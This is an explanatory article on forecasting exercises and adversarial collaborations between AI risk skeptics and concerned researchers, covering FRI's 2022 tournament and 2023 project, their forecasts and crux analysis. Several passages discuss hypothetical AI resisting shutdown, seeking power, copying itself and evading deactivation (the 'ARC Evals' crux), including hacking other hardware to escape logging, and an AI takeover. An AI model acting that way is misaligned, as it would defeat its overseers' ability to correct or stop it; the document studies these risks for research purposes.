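# Adversarial collaborations and common-ground exercises between AI risk optimists and pessimists

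## Who disagrees about AI risk, and what is an adversarial collaboration?

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which opponents agree in advance on how to test their disagreement, usually with a neutral moderator. Psychologists devised the method for disputes over experiments. In recent years a few groups have applied it, or looser exercises in the same spirit, to the question of whether artificial intelligence is likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, which no experiment can settle directly. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, had 11 skeptical forecasters and 11 people worried about AI work together for eight weeks. In November 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published a joint statement of the common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, two opposed accounts of AI's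 future.

### The two camps

People who expect a catastrophe usually argue that companies will build AI systems more capable than humans at nearly everything, that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue what people want, and that a system with other goals would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Doubters reject different parts of this argument. Some think AI that powerful is a long way off. Others grant that it may come soon but think people would notice and correct dangerous systems, or that killing everyone would remain extremely hard even for a very capable machine. The two sides can therefore disagree about when a catastrophe might happen as well as whether it will. These questions are easy to confuse, because someone who expects the danger in 2300 will give a very low probability of catastrophe by 2100 without believing that AI is safe.

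*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists well-known researchers' guesses at the risk, known informally as p(doom), which range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to nearly 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Differences in familiarity with AI safety ideas may explain part of this spread. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. Causation could run either way, since people who already worry have more reason to learn the ideas.

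"Optimist" and "pessimist" are loose labels. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned risks of roughly 10–25% in interviews, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, yet all three run companies that build AI. Many of the "skeptics" in FRI's 2023 project, who qualified for the group by putting the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, did not think of themselves as relaxed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote one of them in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the project's March 2024 report, as writing "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high." The labels also don't show how much good a person expects from AI, since a skeptic may simply think the technology is overrated. FRI's terms, "skeptics" and "concerned participants," are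 narrower and safer because they refer to a probability for one kind of event by one date.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI's researchers had measured the gap a year earlier in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The rest were specialists in AI, biological threats, nuclear war and related subjects, mostly from universities, research labs or think tanks.

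Participants worked through 59 questions in four stages, described in economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). Each person first forecast alone. Participants then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and discussions and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this.

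Paying people for accurate forecasts is the usual way to make them careful, but it works poorly for questions about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments have this problem because feedback on accuracy arrives too slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. A forecaster who wrongly dismissed extinction also could not be penalized afterward. The organizers therefore promised accuracy prizes only for questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used what they call reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict one another's forecasts and earn more for predicting them well. They also offered prizes for good written reasoning, to give participants a financial motive to persuade one another.

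On AI, the organizers asked about two events. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with FRI, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30 people) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
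| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely. The experts also gave higher probabilities for other dangers, but the gap in percentage points was largest for AI. The expert medians come from only about 30 people, who had volunteered for months of unusual work, so they are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

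Different expectations about timing explain some of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. Under this assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

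Much of the remaining argument was about means and motives. According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' written reasoning, participants with low estimates doubted that an AI would have any ill intent, and pointed out that millions of people live in remote places where killing them would take an AI considerable effort for little gain. Those with high estimates replied that there are many possible means, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. They added that an AI would not need malice, since it might act first to prevent its own shutdown or use up resources that people need to live.

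It is unclear how far these forecasts should be trusted. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. This could support the skeptics if that skill goes with accuracy about the distant future, but nobody knows whether it does. Superforecasters also owed their advantage on this measure to predicting one another, since they and the experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The result may only reflect that superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Estimates of tiny probabilities are also unstable. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) about its next steps, notes that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them to think about it, and then overestimate its probability. Superforecasters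 and experts were about equally accurate overall in FRI's later *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions answered by mid-2025.

### Why nobody budged, according to the critics

The organizers had expected discussion to bring the groups together, but Morris reports that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that divided them most, including extinction from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which carries less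 risk of embarrassment when the results won't be known for decades.

Critics had a simpler explanation, that the discussion had been poor, and Rosenberg and colleagues collect several versions of it. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing many other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underrated, after spending so long among people who took it for granted. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw comments and messages dwindle over the months. Some people also suspected that the experts talked too much to people who shared their outlook and too little to thoughtful skeptics.

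Participants who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had more practical complaints. Feedback from teammates could take over a week, and by then one participant had forgotten the reasoning behind the original forecast. The teammates were a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls because they had never known a comment thread to get people to update their beliefs. Another commenter pointed to the dropout rates, which were 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts.

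These complaints are believable. If shallow engagement and weak advocates for the risk case kept the groups' views apart, then better advocates, fewer topics and real conversation should bring them closer. FRI designed its 2023 project partly to test this prediction.

### What makes a collaboration adversarial

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named adversarial collaboration. He had grown tired of the standard academic exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which either side rarely concedes a point. For a 2001 paper, he designed experiments together with Ralph Hertwig, who held the opposing view, while Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. They were studying a well-known error. When told about a woman with a history of political activism, many people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.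 Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed over whether the error goes away when people are asked how many such women out of a hundred would fit each description.

Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist known for research on superforecasters, later adopted the method and helped bring it to AI risk as a co-author of both FRI studies. As Rosenberg and colleagues describe the method, each side must show that it can state the other's view fairly, and the two sides then agree, before any results are in, on what kinds of data would oblige each to move toward the other. A neutral umpire often holds them to it.

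These steps work largely because of their order. People who have to restate an argument to its owner's satisfaction find out whether they were rejecting the argument or a cruder version of it. Morris suggests checking this with an "ideological Turing test", in which a person tries to write the other side's case so well that readers cannot tell the writer from a real believer. Only after passing could that person offer a rebuttal, and the other side would have to show that it understood the rebuttal before answering. Agreeing in writing beforehand on what each result would mean makes it much harder to explain away an unwelcome one.

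Kahneman and Hertwig could run their experiment, but no experiment can test forecasts about 2100, so an adversarial collaboration about AI risk needs a substitute. FRI uses cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main disputed question. The answers to FRI's cruxes should usually arrive by 2030. Good cruxes are hard to write. On many of the 2022 tournament's short-run questions, experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts even though they disagreed strongly about extinction. An event favors one view over another only if it was more probable under that view, so, as Morris points out, the answers to such questions cannot show who is right about 2100.

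In a public debate about AI risk, by contrast, the speakers address an audience and do well by attacking the easiest version of the opposing case. Any vote at the end measures how the audience's opinions changed. The speakers usually haven't committed to what would change their own minds.

A joint statement is friendlier than a debate but less demanding than an adversarial collaboration. The participants look for sentences they can all sign, which they can do without an umpire, a test or any change of mind. This is useful when outsiders have exaggerated the disagreement. But the wording can also hide disagreement. Two people can sign the same sentence about "strong" AI while one expects it in three years and the other in thirty, and this happens more easily when the sentence is more general.

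Exercises of this kind can produce shared claims, agreed tests or changed beliefs, but achieving one does not guarantee the others. The organizers of the 2022 tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, so they shared a practical claim about priorities even though their estimates of the danger stayed several times apart.

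Agreeing on a test commits both sides to take a future result seriously, but neither has to change its mind now. The test's value depends on whether the result will be clear enough for both sides to accept and informative enough to matter to them.

Changed beliefs are the hardest of these to get and the easiest to misread. A forecaster whose estimate falls during an eight-week project may have been persuaded by an opponent's argument or by something in the news. We can tell which only from the forecaster's stated reasons, and people are sometimes wrong about why they changed their minds.

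## How was the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration run, and did the two groups move?

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a project designed to address complaints about the tournament. FRI recruited fewer people, gave them a single subject, paid them by the hour and arranged regular video calls between the two sides. It also looked for advocates who were rated highly by people worried about AI risk. A peer-reviewed article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

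### Who took part

All 11 skeptics came from the 2022 tournament; nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They had given low forecasts and had stood out to FRI's researchers or other participants for their careful reasoning and cooperative manner. This made them promising partners for a long discussion, but they had already heard many arguments about AI risk during the tournament and remained unconvinced.

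For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, including people from the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the group's 11 members also had strong public records of forecasting short-run events, so the two groups were not simply AI experts and forecasters.

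The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100, lasted at least a million years, and left under 1 million people or under $1 trillion of yearly world output. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. This could include a terrorist using AI to design a deadly virus, as well as an AI acting on its own.

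### Eight weeks of argument

FRI asked participants for 3 to 10 hours a week and paid for up to 10. Individual totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours, with a median of 80 for the skeptics and 31 for the other side. Part of the difference came from extra preparation, apparently because FRI thought the skeptics were more likely to lack exposure to the other side's arguments. FRI asked them to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky about how AI could transform the world within decades, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy.

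Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. In one thread, a skeptic with the alias Eve posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, a technical lead at the Russian company Yandex, about a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone to get more resources. Plakhov objected that engineers don't set goals like that. They penalize excessive or overcomplicated solutions, a practice called regularization, so a real system would aim to make a lot of paper clips quickly and cheaply and would gain nothing from making a quadrillion. He thought such a system might steal or injure people but would have no reason to end the world.

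Wesley, a concerned participant, answered 16 days later. He wrote that most worried machine-learning researchers didn't hold the view under attack, and instead feared an AI that understood its instructions but didn't care about them. Wesley also cited a technical paper whose results on power-seeking covered systems with limited goals. Eve accused Wesley of "pattern-matching" and complained that the paper never mentioned regularization. Wesley replied that it covered the same idea under other names. Eve then took the blame for the heated tone. After taking several long posts to work out what they were arguing about, the two agreed to look for a narrower question.

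To speed this up, each participant had a one-on-one video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. Each was asked to summarize the other's view before the pair looked for possible cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator.

### The forecasts at the start and the end

Rosenberg and colleagues give these probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100:

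| Group | When | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001%–3% |
| Skeptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4%–65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times the skeptics' at the end. The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group's median fell.

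With 11 people in a group, the median is simply the sixth-highest forecast, so one person can move it. Rosenberg and colleagues list every participant's forecasts, and the same person held the middle position in the concerned group before and after. This person went from 25% to 20%, and had they stayed put, the median would have stayed at 25% despite the other five reductions. The skeptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% also depends on one participant. Their mean went the other way, because some of the less skeptical members lowered their estimates. By that measure, the skeptics moved slightly further from the people they were arguing with. (The listed final forecasts of the concerned group average 23.4%, a little under the published mean.)

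The list also shows that views varied within each group. By the end, the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%, so they were closer to each other than to anyone in their own group.

Part of the disagreement might have come from the strict definition, under which a disaster that killed most of humanity might not count if enough survivors eventually recovered. FRI therefore also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecasts were 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned group, a smaller ratio than under the strict definition but still a very large gap.

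### Why people changed their forecasts

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by the time the project ended, politicians and the public were paying much more attention to AI risk. Three of the six gave this kind of reason for lowering their forecasts.

The participant with the largest change in the project, from 60% to 30%, attributed it partly to a shift in public opinion that made coordination and a slowdown in AI research more likely. They mentioned a public statement on AI risk that many leading figures had just signed. The person at the median, who went from 25% to 20%, said the reaction of relevant people in recent months had exceeded already fairly high expectations. A third went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, which their original estimate had mostly left out. These three people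 account for 38 of the 55 percentage points in total reductions across the concerned group.

The skeptics' arguments, as well as the news, may have influenced these three participants. The skeptics had been arguing that society would respond as the danger became visible, and in April and May 2023 it seemed to be doing so. The third participant's reason, that they had left regulation out, is close to what a skeptic would have told them. Still, none of the three credited the other side, and they might well have made the same changes just from reading newspapers in those weeks.

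Of the other three, one gave no reason for going from 4% to 2.4%. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had assumed. The third, who had the highest forecast in the project, said the forum discussion and the short forecasting exercises had led them to give more weight to an AI taking control without promptly killing everyone, perhaps because it needed time to use up the Earth's resources. They went from 65% to 55% and put 10% on a takeover without extinction. So this person was persuaded that an AI takeover might not meet the definition of existential catastrophe, rather than that a takeover was less likely.

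Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one stayed put. The eleventh only corrected a typing error. The discussion shows up more often in their reasons, though its effects were small and sometimes temporary:

- One skeptic raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. They had also learned that someone else in the discussion was more worried than they had expected. After the project formally ended they kept thinking, came to expect that regulation would slow the technology, and finished at 2%, below their starting point of 3%.
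- Another went from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly on learning how worried some of AI's own developers were. While preparing for a call, they looked again at the $1 trillion threshold, worked out that it implied the death of at least 85% of humanity, and came back down to 0.2%.
- A third remarked on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then saw the problem. A forecast should already include what its owner expects to learn, so someone who expects to revise mostly upward should revise now. They multiplied their forecast by ten, and later changed it again "with frankly very little in the way of logic." It ended at 0.0001%, or one in a million.
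- A fourth doubled their forecast simply because most people were above them, which still left it lower than where they had started.

Among the skeptics, the largest rise in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%. This participant had come to worry that conflict might break out while AI systems were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior. They also gave more weight to the possibility of an AI with no connection to humans. These are substantive changes of mind about how a catastrophe could happen, but the participant attributed them to their own thinking and did not say whether anyone had prompted it.

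### Could each side state the other's case?

FRI checked for misunderstanding with a survey at the end of the project that asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The researchers then grouped the answers by theme. The next table compares the skeptics' own case for low risk with the concerned participants' account of it:

| Skeptics' own arguments | As the concerned group summarized them |
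|---|---|
| Many separate things would have to go wrong by 2100 | Many things, some without precedent, would have to go wrong |
| Killing everyone is hard, and many could survive | Killing everyone is much harder than killing many |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | The case is mostly theory, with little evidence |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | People have controlled other dangerous technologies |
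| Little evidence shows that AIs will want to do mass harm | No separate heading |
| 2100 is too soon, even if dangerous AI comes eventually | No separate heading |

The same comparison for the case for high risk:

| Concerned group's own arguments | As the skeptics summarized them |
|---|---|
| Survival requires many things to go right | No separate heading |
| Past rates are a poor guide to a transformative technology | Usual forecasting tools fail in unprecedented situations |
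| Progress is fast and getting faster | Progress has been fast, often faster than predicted |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| Nobody knows how to solve alignment | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Short-term incentives will make developers careless | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| No separate heading | Powerful, poorly understood technology is inherently risky |
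| Rarely mentioned | Extreme dangers deserve caution even if they are unlikely |

Most rows match well, and some of the gaps are less serious than they look. For example, two concerned participants commented that an AI might see no point in killing everyone or would have to actively want to. Another said that the skeptics' most helpful point was how long it takes to integrate AI into the economy. This makes it unlikely that the skeptics were simply unfamiliar with the case for AI risk.

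A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that, in the second table, the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. This may mean little, since the survey quotation that Rosenberg and colleagues give for that argument comes from a single person. But the skeptics also often offered the argument that we should be careful about terrible outcomes even when they are improbable, which a skeptic can accept without changing any forecast. People who put the risk at 25% don't think the outcome is improbable, and they argued that disaster happens by default unless someone prevents it.

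In a recorded call, Wesley asked Blake, a skeptic with a forecast of about one in a thousand, whether Blake expected AI far more capable than humans not to arrive this century, or to arrive and be fine. Blake didn't rule out either, but said that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how these views led to a forecast of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving a lot of room for outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley then asked why almost all of those outcomes should be good. The moderator said "I still feel confused" when they ran out of time.

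Both could list the considerations on the other side, but neither could reconstruct how much weight the other gave to each one or how those weights produced the other's number. A survey of best arguments tests whether people know the considerations, but largely doesn't test whether they understand how the other side weighs them to reach a number.

### How far does this rule out misunderstanding?

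Rosenberg and colleagues call the study "moderate evidence" against poor engagement and misunderstanding as explanations in their executive summary, but "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better because FRI's own staff judged how well the summaries matched, nobody ran an ideological Turing test, and FRI didn't directly ask participants whether the other side understood them.

The researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned participants, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that their opponents had misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong. These are decent figures for two groups who disagreed this much,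 but participants could be satisfied without having been understood. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper level of understanding, beyond summarizing arguments, that takes longer to reach.

The choice of participants limits the result further. FRI wanted people who disagreed strongly, and it drew its skeptics from those who had kept low forecasts through the earlier tournament, which excluded anyone the same arguments had already persuaded. The study is therefore informative about committed, well-read doubters but offers little evidence of how an undecided person would respond to 80 hours of reading and discussion. FRI recruited the concerned side largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, a movement focused on doing the most good, where worry about AI is common. This answers the complaint that the tournament lacked able advocates for the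 risk case, but it may have missed people who worry about AI for other reasons or explain their worry differently.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem for interpreting the small changes that did occur. FRI could have asked similar people to make the same forecasts in April and again in June without talking to the other side. If their estimates had also dropped from around 25% to 20%, the news would be enough to explain the change. If they had stayed at 25%, the discussion would deserve more credit than the participants gave it. The discussion may even have kept the skeptics from becoming more worried after they saw GPT-4 and the public reaction to it. With only eleven people a side, a comparison group would not have revealed small effects, but it would have shown whether there were large ones.

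It is also unclear how much movement anyone should have expected. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The share was higher in FRI's project, where 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for some reason other than a typing error. But that count includes small changes, such as one skeptic's move from 0.05% to 0.07%, that a scholar would probably not report in a survey as a change in beliefs.

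## Which near-term events would bring the forecasters closer together?

Eight weeks of argument had hardly moved the two groups, so FRI asked participants to find cruxes, questions that would resolve by about 2030 and might change their minds. It wanted to know how likely each event was, how far it would shift each person's forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and whether it would bring skeptics and concerned participants closer together. The best crux that Rosenberg and colleagues found would remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement, on average.

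### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 ideas on the forum and in the video calls. Every two weeks the staff picked about 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked people to spend about ten minutes on each. This produced 33 "flash" questions. Participants also spent about an hour on each of four more carefully written questions. Three of these returned to subjects from the flash rounds, and the fourth was about explosive economic growth by 2070.

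Each question needed three numbers. Call the ultimate question U (will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?) and the crux C. A participant gave P(U), their overall forecast; P(C), the chance that the crux happens; and P(U|C), their forecast of catastrophe supposing that it does. FRI didn't ask what they would think if the crux failed to happen. It worked this out from the law of total probability:

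P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(¬C) × P(U|¬C)

where ¬C means "not C." Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would put catastrophe at 28% if it did. Those worlds account for 0.35 × 28 = 9.8 of her 20 percentage points. The other 10.2 must come from the 65% of cases in which the crux doesn't happen, so her forecast in those cases has to be 10.2 / 0.65, or about 15.7%.

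This saves each forecaster a question, but it assigns them a number they may never have considered. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay that grew out of FRI's work, recommends asking for both conditional forecasts and treating any mismatch as informative. In its example, someone who first says 10% thinks through a related event and finds that their answers imply 13%.

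### How much would an answer teach one person?

A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. An event that would terrify someone is of little use as a crux if they are sure it won't happen. FRI's measure, the value of information (VOI), combines the two:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬C) × KL(P(U|¬C) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one forecast is from another. Suppose that a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happens. The divergence is then the improvement in score they should expect from replacing their old forecast with the new one, if the new one is right. For a yes-or-no question, with new forecast p and old forecast q:

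KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

FRI used base-10 logarithms. For Alice, moving from 20% to 28% gives a divergence of 0.0080, and moving from 20% to 15.7% gives 0.0027. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of about 0.0045.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens would be worth 0.217 to Alice, the most any question could be worth to her. Her crux is worth 2.08% of that maximum, a small share but similar to that of the concerned group's best questions.

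The maximum depends heavily on a person's starting forecast. It is about 0.24 for someone at 25% but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already almost certain of the answer. FRI chose a logarithmic measure because it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw divergence is nearly nine times as large for the second move. The first move counts for more only after dividing each divergence by the person's maximum, so the percentages are better for comparing the two groups.

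### What each group most wanted to know

This table gives the highest-ranked questions about events by 2030, with each group's median forecast and the median share of the maximum VOI:

| Crux | Chance: skeptics | Chance: concerned | VOI share: skeptics | VOI share: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 tournament's superforecasters put AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, get resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
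| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI that sought power | 5% | 30% | 0.04% | 0.38% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 2% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| The US and China join a body for AI safety standards | 15% | 25% | 0.03% | 0.71% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |
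| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.01% | 1.51% |

Each group's best crux was whether its own peers would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most if the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament came to put the risk at 5% or more, and the concerned group if leading alignment researchers halved their estimates. Participants probably assumed that people who reason as they do would change their minds only for good evidence. But these cruxes are frustrating for anyone trying to settle the dispute, because they leave open what that evidence would be.

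After those, the two groups' lists mostly differed. The concerned group's best questions were mainly about whether people could make AI reliably pursue what they want. Skeptics wanted to see whether anything could kill everyone and whether AI would seek power. An agreed theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2%. The median participant in each group gave such a solution a 5% chance, but the median skeptic wouldn't change their forecast if it arrived.

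Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups' top cruxes didn't overlap, apart from both caring about their peers. But this conclusion depends on ranking questions by raw value of information (VOI). By that measure, the question about evaluators is eighth for the skeptics among those that resolve by 2030. Ranked by share of the maximum VOI, it is second, at 0.90%. If we also use the concerned group's estimate of how likely the event is, but keep the skeptics' own account of how they would react, the skeptics' median VOI for the question rises about 120-fold, because the concerned group thought the event was more likely than the skeptics did.

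Some events would change forecasts a lot but rank low because forecasters think them so unlikely. One flash question described "escalating warning shots," in which AI kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, and then within three years kills at least 100,000 or does $10 billion of damage. On the hour-long version, the median skeptic gave this about a 0.25% chance of happening, but would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if it did. In the other direction, a fall in corporate AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would halve the median skeptic's forecast to 0.05%. A slowdown would make it easier to believe that the danger lay beyond 2100.

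The typical participant's own best question was worth more than the table suggests, at 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. For a concerned participant with a 25% forecast, a crux would be worth about 5.29% if it had a 20% chance of happening and would lower their forecast to 6.2% if it did. Both group figures probably overstate the questions' value, because anyone who makes rough estimates on dozens of questions will overrate a few by accident, and picking each person's highest score tends to select those.

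### Questions that would teach almost nothing

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group:

- US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- AI writing five published academic review articles and five top-ten apps by itself
- a US government requirement to test AI systems before deployment
- a twofold gap between Democrats and Republicans in how many call AI a top priority
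- four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing convergent instrumental goals, such as gathering resources
- at least 40% of a panel of biologists, anthropologists and other scientists agreeing that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals

Participants doubted that a return to US economic growth of more than 4% a year would be much evidence about AI, let alone about extinction, because the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. This is surprising, since people often discuss AI's economic effects as if they would show who is right about its dangers. One participant added that large economic gains could be good or bad news, because they might mean that people had aligned AI well enough to put it to work, or just that it had become more capable.

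A zero can also reflect a badly written question. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important to the risk, yet the median was zero for both questions about it. Ume, a concerned participant, thought researchers could produce the four demonstrations without much difficulty. Wesley, also from the concerned group, said his probabilities depended so much on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless."

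### The crux about dangerous capabilities

The question that did the most to bring typical pairs together became known as "ARC Evals," after an organization (since renamed METR) that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The question is whether this organization or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without direct human help, acquire the resources they need, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. The evaluators must show this in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. They set their own standard for what counts as effective, and if projects disagree, a panel tries to determine the majority view among them.

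The median forecast was 1% among the skeptics and 25% in the concerned group. Forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 25% among the skeptics and from 3% to 60% in the concerned group. Some low forecasts came from people who thought replication was feasible but evasion was hard. Zoe, a concerned participant, noted that copies running on cloud servers leave logs that people could use to track them down, so the AI would need to find other hardware, perhaps by hacking into it.

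Some of the skeptics' higher forecasts reflected the question's wording more than danger. Blake thought evaluators might pressure a model, in artificial conditions, into behavior they would then call a warning sign, and would have gone "far, far lower" on a question about a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. Eve suspected that safety organizations had strong incentives to announce that a model had technically met the conditions. James added that a model might only barely meet all three, and that a positive finding would probably make people work harder on safeguards.

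Most participants agreed on which way a "yes" should move their forecasts. Nine of the 11 skeptics would become more worried and two wouldn't change. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, reasoning that even if most advanced AI were safe, one mistake or one disgruntled person might release an undetectable AI virus. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% according to Rosenberg and colleagues' main results, but to 0.25% according to an appendix.

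Eight of the 11 concerned participants would also become more worried, but three would become less so. Ume's forecast would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a hostile AI that showed all these abilities in a test would have to be clever enough to survive in the wild but not to take over, and foolish enough to reveal itself. If evaluators did report these abilities, it would probably be because a well-aligned system had cooperated with them. Others thought that good evaluations, or the political reaction to them, would lower the risk.

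### When would two people converge?

VOI concerns one person, and two people can each learn a lot from an answer and end up no closer. FRI therefore also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which compares a pair's disagreement now with the disagreement they should expect once the crux resolves:

D = KL(P₁(U) ‖ P₂(U)) + KL(P₂(U) ‖ P₁(U))

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if "yes" + P(¬C) × D if "no"]

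The subscripts stand for the two people. D adds the divergence in both directions so that neither person's forecast is treated as correct. On average, the pair will converge if VOD is positive and move apart if it is negative.

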